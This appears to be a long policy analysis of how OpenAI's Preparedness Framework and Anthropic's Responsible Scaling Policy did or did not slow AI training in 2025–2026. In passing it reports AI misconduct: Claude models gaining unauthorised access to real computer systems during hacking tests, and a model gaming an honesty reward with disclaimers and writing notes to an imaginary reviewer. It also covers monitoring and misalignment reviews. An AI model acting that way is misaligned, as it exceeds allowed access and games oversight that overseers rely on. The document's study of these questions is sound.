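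The same insiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research, the one most closely connected to scaling. OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached even the High level on this measure, but Astra had solved about 32 of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days. OpenAI defines High as a model as useful to every researcher as a capable mid-career engineer was in 2024. People could reasonably disagree about how close Astra comes, and a lenient interpretation would delay the strictest rules.

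OpenAI's new procedures give lower-level staff some power to stop a run. A severe alert from the monitoring system goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27, the staff on call let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff now need a good reason to let a run continue after such an alert, and they can stop it without the chief executive's permission. This rule could prevent another breach, but it only covers pausing individual runs for specific faults and does not limit how capable OpenAI's models become.

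### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published few figures. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing (the computing models use when they run) being monitored. The increase in the company's total computing is smaller. If monitored work took up 30 per cent of the total, for example, monitoring would add about 6 per cent.

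Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. One part of the automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, equivalent to running a thousand chips for just over eight days. These are small amounts for a company that trains frontier models.

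OpenAI probably lost more from the delays. The largest run was on hold for at least ten days, from August 18 to August 28, and for at most about 40 days, if the hold began when OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had started before the hold. Outsiders also do not know whether OpenAI used the reserved chips for other research during the hold. If it did, it lost less than the length of the hold suggests.

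OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so the delay to Astra's release cannot be measured. Only 27 days passed between the first warning that the model might be Critical and its release. OpenAI did give up some of the product's value by restricting what Astra would do for users without special access. The model completed 2.4 per cent of their requests to write a working demonstration of a security flaw, compared with 92 per cent for approved users. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so the restriction turns away legitimate customers as well as criminals.

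### The missing update

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, though it did not promise to. The update could have supplied the missing Critical standard, but it did not come in time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation. In August the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still applied the 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on September 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards from training to deployment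 but is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. No new version was public by early December, three months after Astra's release.

OpenAI may have written a Critical standard for internal use, which would satisfy the table's wording. The company can truthfully say that it followed its framework, but outsiders have little to check that claim against because they can't compare the safeguards Astra received with an unpublished standard.

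Leaders who find a pledge burdensome can keep, break or amend it, or they can leave the wording unchanged and reinterpret it. Reinterpretation is easier to defend than an amendment because critics have no new text to compare with the old one. OpenAI behaved better than the theory predicts in one respect, since it did not weaken the rule shortly before a model reached the threshold. If the next version replaces the instruction to halt with a requirement for stronger safeguards, the written policy will match what the company did in August.

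### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** Yes, about 16 months before. But OpenAI never published the standard that would end a halt, so it could decide what was sufficient after seeing the model.
2. **Who could say no?** The chief executive or his delegate could, and the board could overrule them. Safety and security staff can now pause a run after a severe alert.
3. **Did they?** OpenAI's leaders held back some training, including the largest planned run. There is no public record of anyone refusing them permission to continue, so this looks more like restraint than constraint.
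4. **What did it cost?** It cost two weeks of some RL training, between ten days and about six weeks on the largest run, and extra computing for monitoring. OpenAI has not shown how much progress it lost.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** The breach explains the first pause better than the framework does. The threshold probably made the rules for Astra stricter afterwards. A model that reached Critical without a recent accident would show much more clearly whether the threshold can slow OpenAI down by itself.

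## Anthropic's pledge to pause training, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI kept the wording of its rule and decided what the rule meant as Astra approached the threshold. Anthropic's rule was plainer. It pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, before it had declared that any model required a pause.

The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework that Anthropic published on September 19, 2023. It was the first such framework from an AI company. Eleven other companies have since published one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

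### How the first version worked

The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to more capable models, such as one that could help people make a biological weapon. Each level had release rules to stop customers from misusing a model and security rules to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

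Anthropic's central promise, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they were about to outgrow its safeguards. The words "and/or" left some room to delay deployment without pausing scaling. The security conditions were the part most likely to affect training, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that these conditions "could trigger a pause all on their own".

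To detect danger in advance, Anthropic was also supposed to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. A model that passed was meant to stay below the threshold until its effective compute had grown sixfold, so testing again at fourfold would have given Anthropic time to stop.

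The pledge had an exception from the start. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Like OpenAI's clause about rivals, the exception made the company's duties depend partly on what other developers did.

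### Eight revisions

Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that models are far from a threshold; added a threshold for AI research; stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as an automatic trigger | Kept the pledge, but left more to judgement |
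| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for weapons programmes run by states; dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance | Added thresholds, but Anthropic could reach one level without having said what would trigger the next |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Made ASL-3 easier to meet |
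| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy | Dropped the pledge |
| 3.1, April 2 | Clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Created no new duty |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Strengthened a check on Anthropic's reports |
| 3.3, May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Appears to have raised the threshold |
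| 3.4, July 8 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; let Anthropic limit fully unredacted reports to 200 employees | Narrowed one trigger and reduced scrutiny by staff |

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors. Anthropic says its governance rules are similar to the earlier ones. The changelog does not record how directors voted or what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected to dropping the pledge.

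Some of the 2024 changes followed lapses. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some specified tests without updating the policy. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, which is plausible for 2024 models. But it then doubled the three-month interval and dropped the fixed buffer because it could not measure one reliably. The buffer was supposed to give Anthropic time to stop training before a model became dangerous, and without it the company had to judge for itself how much warning it would get.

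Hubinger had defended the original policy partly because Anthropic had promised to work out what would halt scaling after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it put ASL-3 into effect. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade.

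### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

The RSP most clearly changed Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025, when the company activated ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has since described the evidence on these risks as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

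Anthropic had prepared for months. In October 2024 it published plans for classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and for responding quickly to newly discovered ways around them. It also planned to require several people's approval for access to model weights, limit which software could run on staff computers, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

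These measures affect releases and security. None limits the size or number of training runs, and there is no public sign that Anthropic delayed a run to finish the measures. In autumn 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the RSP had so far come into force mainly to address misuse by people.

Anthropic's leaders might have built the classifiers without a rule requiring them, since they had long worried about biological weapons. The company says the RSP helped a large and growing organisation treat safeguards as urgent by making them a condition of launching and training models. If so, the rule constrained product teams more than it constrained the leaders, who could use it to settle arguments about priorities.

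Anthropic also says it met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", so this was a fairly easy test of the pledge. Even then, compliance was incomplete, as Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on an independent blog.

### Two weeks in February 2026

Anthropic was approaching a harder test of its policy, over AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them.

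On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, kept only a much higher threshold for AI research, and dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case.

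The timing is a reason to doubt the rule. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the affirmative case would have. It also announced the change openly and explained that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

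| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither customers nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with defences against theft by states |
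| Sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, record all critical development work, and test models for misalignment | Protect against states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

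Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It did weaken its promises about later models, and those promises matter more for scaling.

A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal required the company to show that its models had become safer.

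Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. The reports cover models that only employees use, if those models pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Including internal models is an improvement, but Anthropic has up to 30 days after it identifies such a model to publish an analysis, so staff can already be using the model to build its successor before the analysis appears.

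The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any resulting plans for training or release. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from rivals' models. Outside review is required only if the public version of the report omits important evidence and the model is "highly capable", a term tied to the research threshold. Reviewers can publicly criticise Anthropic's reasoning but cannot stop a training run.

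### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay "AI development and deployment" in two situations, both involving highly capable models.

In one, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

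The most likely danger falls between these two situations. If even one careless rival is a month behind, Anthropic has no significant lead and not every competitor is safe, so neither condition requires it to wait.

The size of Anthropic's lead also limits how long a delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and considers any lead of at least three months significant. If it stops while its rival continues at the same pace, its duty to delay expires after about two months, even if the model is no safer. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has written, so the duty might never apply.

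The appendix also requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's new safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it does not require any delay. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which is a weaker promise than the "commit to pause" it wrote in 2023.

### The argument from competition

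Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. Its argument starts from the premise that society should care about the total risk from all developers. Few critics dispute this, but Anthropic's own models add to that total, and they add more when the company is ahead. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only when a rival had crossed a threshold first or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little to the total risk. Version 3 lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, and Mowshowitz objects to this change.

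Anthropic then predicts that its rivals would carry on, so that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but they think a pause would also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have pushed others to act. Both sides have some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so rivals do copy it, but they would give up far more by stopping a training run than by publishing a document. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

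The argument is also that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. This is persuasive for a year-long pause, which could drive away customers, investors and staff, but much weaker for a six-week pause, during which researchers could go on studying existing models.

The old pledge set no limit on the length of a pause, and Anthropic feared that some pauses would never end. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If the higher safety levels had required such security, Anthropic would have had to pause training until governments helped. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

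Even if all of this is true, a pause also reduces the risk from Anthropic's own models. It makes the world less safe only if that reduction is smaller than the added risk from careless rivals gaining influence and safety research slowing. Anthropic gives reasons to think the added risk is large, but it does not estimate either amount. Every lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that all of them stopped.

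Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem and wants governments to help solve it. Williams and Freund replied in March 2026 that, by its own logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's later proposals for legislation partly answer this criticism.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered burdensome duties. Removing those duties makes it easier for the company to be honest, but also means that less happens when it is. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people less than a pause would.

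They compare three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception about rivals, or drop it openly. They prefer the last because they think it is better to be honest about limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They also suggest duties that Anthropic could have taken on alone without giving up much, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a set level of ability. The argument from competition does not explain why Anthropic left these out.

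### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The RSP always allowed revisions, and Anthropic called it a living document, but its staff often described it as more binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like a sailor tied to a mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thinks that people relied on these assurances when deciding whether to support the company, and that Anthropic benefited from them.

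Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and joined Anthropic after the first version, replied that companies do not yet know enough to choose binding rules wisely. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and had expected more cooperation from governments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed version 3.0 among the company's failings, and that Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility.

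Both sides have a point. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for breaking its word. New promises from Anthropic are less credible, because recruits and rivals have to ask how long they will last.

### Risk reports and METR's reviews

Version 3.0 replaced a duty to act with a duty to explain, so its value depends on how good the explanations are. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 risk report that deals with AI systems automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought Anthropic had not shown this. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that emerged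 after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests.

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claims in its argument, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. The company also discussed its own mistakes, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

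Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

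If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens as models become more capable. A favourable report about July's models is therefore of little help in deciding whether Anthropic should train the next one. The old policy could in principle have required a pause if Anthropic failed to show that its safeguards were adequate, but version 3.0 did not require the company to act on METR's criticism, so any pressure to respond had to come from those who read it.

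The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, which is some evidence of good faith. Anthropic has since offered deeper access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets METR's researchers use internal systems much as employees do.

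In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A week before July 15, Anthropic had narrowed its definition of automated AI research. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. If computing and methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the speed would produce an 81-fold gain in a year.

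The July revision clarified that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is evidence that this has not begun. The definition is sensible, but it makes a poor early warning, because automation could be replacing other sources of progress for some time before overall progress speeds up.

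More reviews of this kind will help only if reviewers have something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Under version 1, by contrast, an outsider with access could at least have checked whether Anthropic had tested on time and whether a required safeguard existed.

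### How far the pledge bound Anthropic

The pledge caused no known pause in 29 months, and Anthropic could change the thresholds, the tests and the pledge itself, so one could conclude that it never bound the company. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and Mowshowitz reports that the estimate has fallen to about zero. But Anthropic had removed the pledge by then, so the estimate is weak evidence about the earlier years.

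But a company has little reason to remove a promise that does not constrain it. Anthropic expected the higher safety levels to require safeguards it might be unable to build, and it accepted hostile headlines and a loss of trust to avoid having to choose between pausing training and breaking its word. Its leaders must have taken the pledge somewhat seriously, or they could have kept the flattering wording and ignored it later.

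The most likely explanation is that the pledge bound Anthropic while compliance was manageable. It helped produce the ASL-3 safeguards, which the company could build without falling behind. When compliance threatened to stop training for a long time, the company amended the pledge, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The amendment may have been right, and the argument from competition is serious, but it means that the pledge could delay a scaling decision only as long as the chief executive and the board wanted to keep it. Internal plans showing that Anthropic had postponed or shrunk a training run to stay below a threshold would be evidence of a stronger effect, but none are public.

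### The five questions

1. **Was the rule written beforehand?** Yes, in 2023. But Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels at which a long pause was most likely, and it removed the pledge before declaring that it had reached them.
2. **Who could say no?** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse to train or release a model, and the board could refuse to amend the policy. Nobody outside the company had a veto over training.
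3. **Did they?** There is no public record of anyone refusing a training run because of the pledge, or of the board rejecting an amendment.
4. **What did it cost?** The ASL-3 safeguards took months of work, at a price Anthropic called reasonable. The pledge caused no known delay to training, and removing it cost the company some of its credibility.
5. **What else could explain the outcome?** Anthropic's leaders may have wanted strong biological safeguards anyway. New laws that require published safety frameworks may have made an impractical pledge riskier to keep, though Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with them.

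## Anthropic holds back models and delays training, 2026

After February 2026, Anthropic had almost no remaining written obligation to pause. It still slowed itself down in four ways before the end of the year, two of which directly affected training.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but declined to release it to the public (InfoQ, 2026). The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in it first.

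No rule required this decision. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, that the decision did not stem from the RSP. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the RSP has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic described the choice as its own and did not name the person or body that made it.

Customers waited much longer than employees for access. An early version of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. Staff began using it on February 24, the same week Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and six weeks before the public heard of the model. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, trusted partners received the same model without those safeguards,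 under the name Mythos 5. This model was more capable than any the company had trained before, so withholding Mythos Preview had not stopped Anthropic from building a stronger model.

The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of public sales, which was probably a lot of money, since Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. A shortage of chips to serve the public could have led to the same decision, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason. Outsiders could easily confirm that the public had no access, but they had little way to check what employees did with the model. Anthropic planned to show some outside reviewers the redacted passages of its risk assessment and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic).

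### Several weeks without some training, August

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another, involving Mythos 5. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, for which the testers had removed the models' usual safeguards. In the first three, another organisation had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet.

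Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, disclosed that the company had then paused "higher-risk" RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. The scale of the pause is unclear. Anthropic mentions pausing only the riskier environments, but its statement that "the majority of RL has resumed" suggests that much of its RL had stopped, though nothing suggests that pretraining had.

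Anthropic used the time to build a monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a training environment. It cited no rule requiring the pause, and as at OpenAI, the incidents were the obvious cause. A few weeks earlier, in mid-August, the company had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported. The pause was probably still in force then or had only just ended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the company's fuller position, that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Pausing to repair the safeguards does not strictly contradict this, but few people who heard it would have guessed that some training had stopped.

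Anthropic also disclosed two earlier interruptions that it had not announced at the time. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code, and had learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were creating them faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

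These interruptions are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than a public announcement would have been, because they did nothing for its reputation for months. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for them, since a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product.

Anthropic did not say how much the August pause cost. It planned for METR to independently review the incidents, not the pause. Confirming the pause would require records of which environments stopped and on which days.

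### The next pretraining run moves to January

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first. The sequel, published on November 30, outlined a law and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily in the meantime.

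Most importantly, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it then had, and that it would spend the time mainly on those two goals, especially on protecting the model's weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic's leaders set this standard shortly before the run, and they will also decide whether the company has met it. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The RSP still requires a delay in two narrow situations, both of which depend on what rivals are doing,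 but Amodei gave neither as a reason for this delay.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because rivals are close behind. It would be less substantial if Anthropic had little to pretrain in December anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one group of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as part of a normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. That is a good argument against an outright lie, but a conveniently timed delay would not require anyone to lie.

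Internal training plans and figures for chip use would settle the question, as they would for the invented company Northlight. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic and may be able to see such records, but the public will learn the answer only if the evaluators publish it.

Another possible cause of the delay is Anthropic's discovery of weaknesses in cryptography. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. Amodei had written that no safety or security incident caused the delay, nor any credible concern about one. His statement may be true even if the discovery made Anthropic's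 leaders more afraid that someone would steal the next model, because a discovery is not an incident.

### Launches on hold and a 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, and he gave no end date for it and no estimate of the lost revenue. Separately, the company had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. As with Mythos Preview, outsiders can see whether a new model is on sale, but not whether the classifiers are good enough or what launch dates the company had planned.

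The last measure is small but applies directly to scaling. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. The period is less than a quarter of the 60 days he proposes as a legal minimum.

Much depends on when the 14 days begin. A company that counts from the end of training could still let researchers use early versions of a model before then. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview in February. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at greater capability. A team that uses a new model to repair training environments, for example, might reasonably call the work either safety or capability research.

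annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make such a wait checkable. Each time a developer saves a version of a model that it may want to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but any change to them would produce a different one. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. An auditor who finds staff using a version with no hash on file, or with one filed last week, has found a violation. The auditor would still need access to the company's computers to see which versions are running, and Anthropic has not announced a scheme of this kind.

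### How much time the delays buy

Forecasters estimate that these measures would delay the most dangerous AI systems by between two days and several months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the latest model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of Claude before people lose control and multiplied that by 14 days.

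| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
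| 14-day wait for every new model | Loss of control after six generations | 84 days | Häggström |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the pretraining delay happens once, while the wait applies to each new model and its effects accumulate. They accumulate for longer when the milestone is further away, which is why the 14-day wait delays automated research by two weeks and superintelligence by more than five weeks.

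Häggström's figure is higher because he assumed, in order to be generous to Amodei, that no progress happens during a wait. Gould and Bostock assume that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The time lost in each wait is then roughly

wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

Suppose each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the last. In 14 days with the old model, researchers complete work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. Over thirteen such delays, they would lose about 36 days. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how small losses can add up to a total like Gould and Bostock's.

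Both sets of forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, assumptions he calls generous. Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped, in his September essay, pacing might provide.

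The figures don't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work stops a foreign intelligence service from stealing the next model, the delay is worthwhile even though it barely slowed the field.

### The share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei announced the delays 11 days later, and the shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened.

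This complicates the view that the delay is a costly signal in Spence's sense. If investors reward a company for announcing a delay, a company that doesn't care about safety can profit by announcing one too.

However, the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay itself. They learned of the delay, the release pause and the legislative proposals together, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough. Headlines in CyberScoop and Fortune also presented the postponed training run as a postponed release, so some traders may have reacted to a decision that Anthropic had not made. The stock was volatile anyway, and had fallen below its offer price within a week of listing.

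Anthropic announced the delay after the share sale, which does not fit the simplest commercial explanation, that it wanted safety news to help sell the shares. It may instead have waited so that buyers would not ask about a late model. The run had been due to start in November, so the company's leaders may have known of the delay while they were selling shares, but Amodei did not say when they decided to delay it.

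Critics, employees and lawmakers all seem more likely audiences for a safety announcement than shareholders. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Democrats had just won control of the House after promising to prioritise AI regulation.

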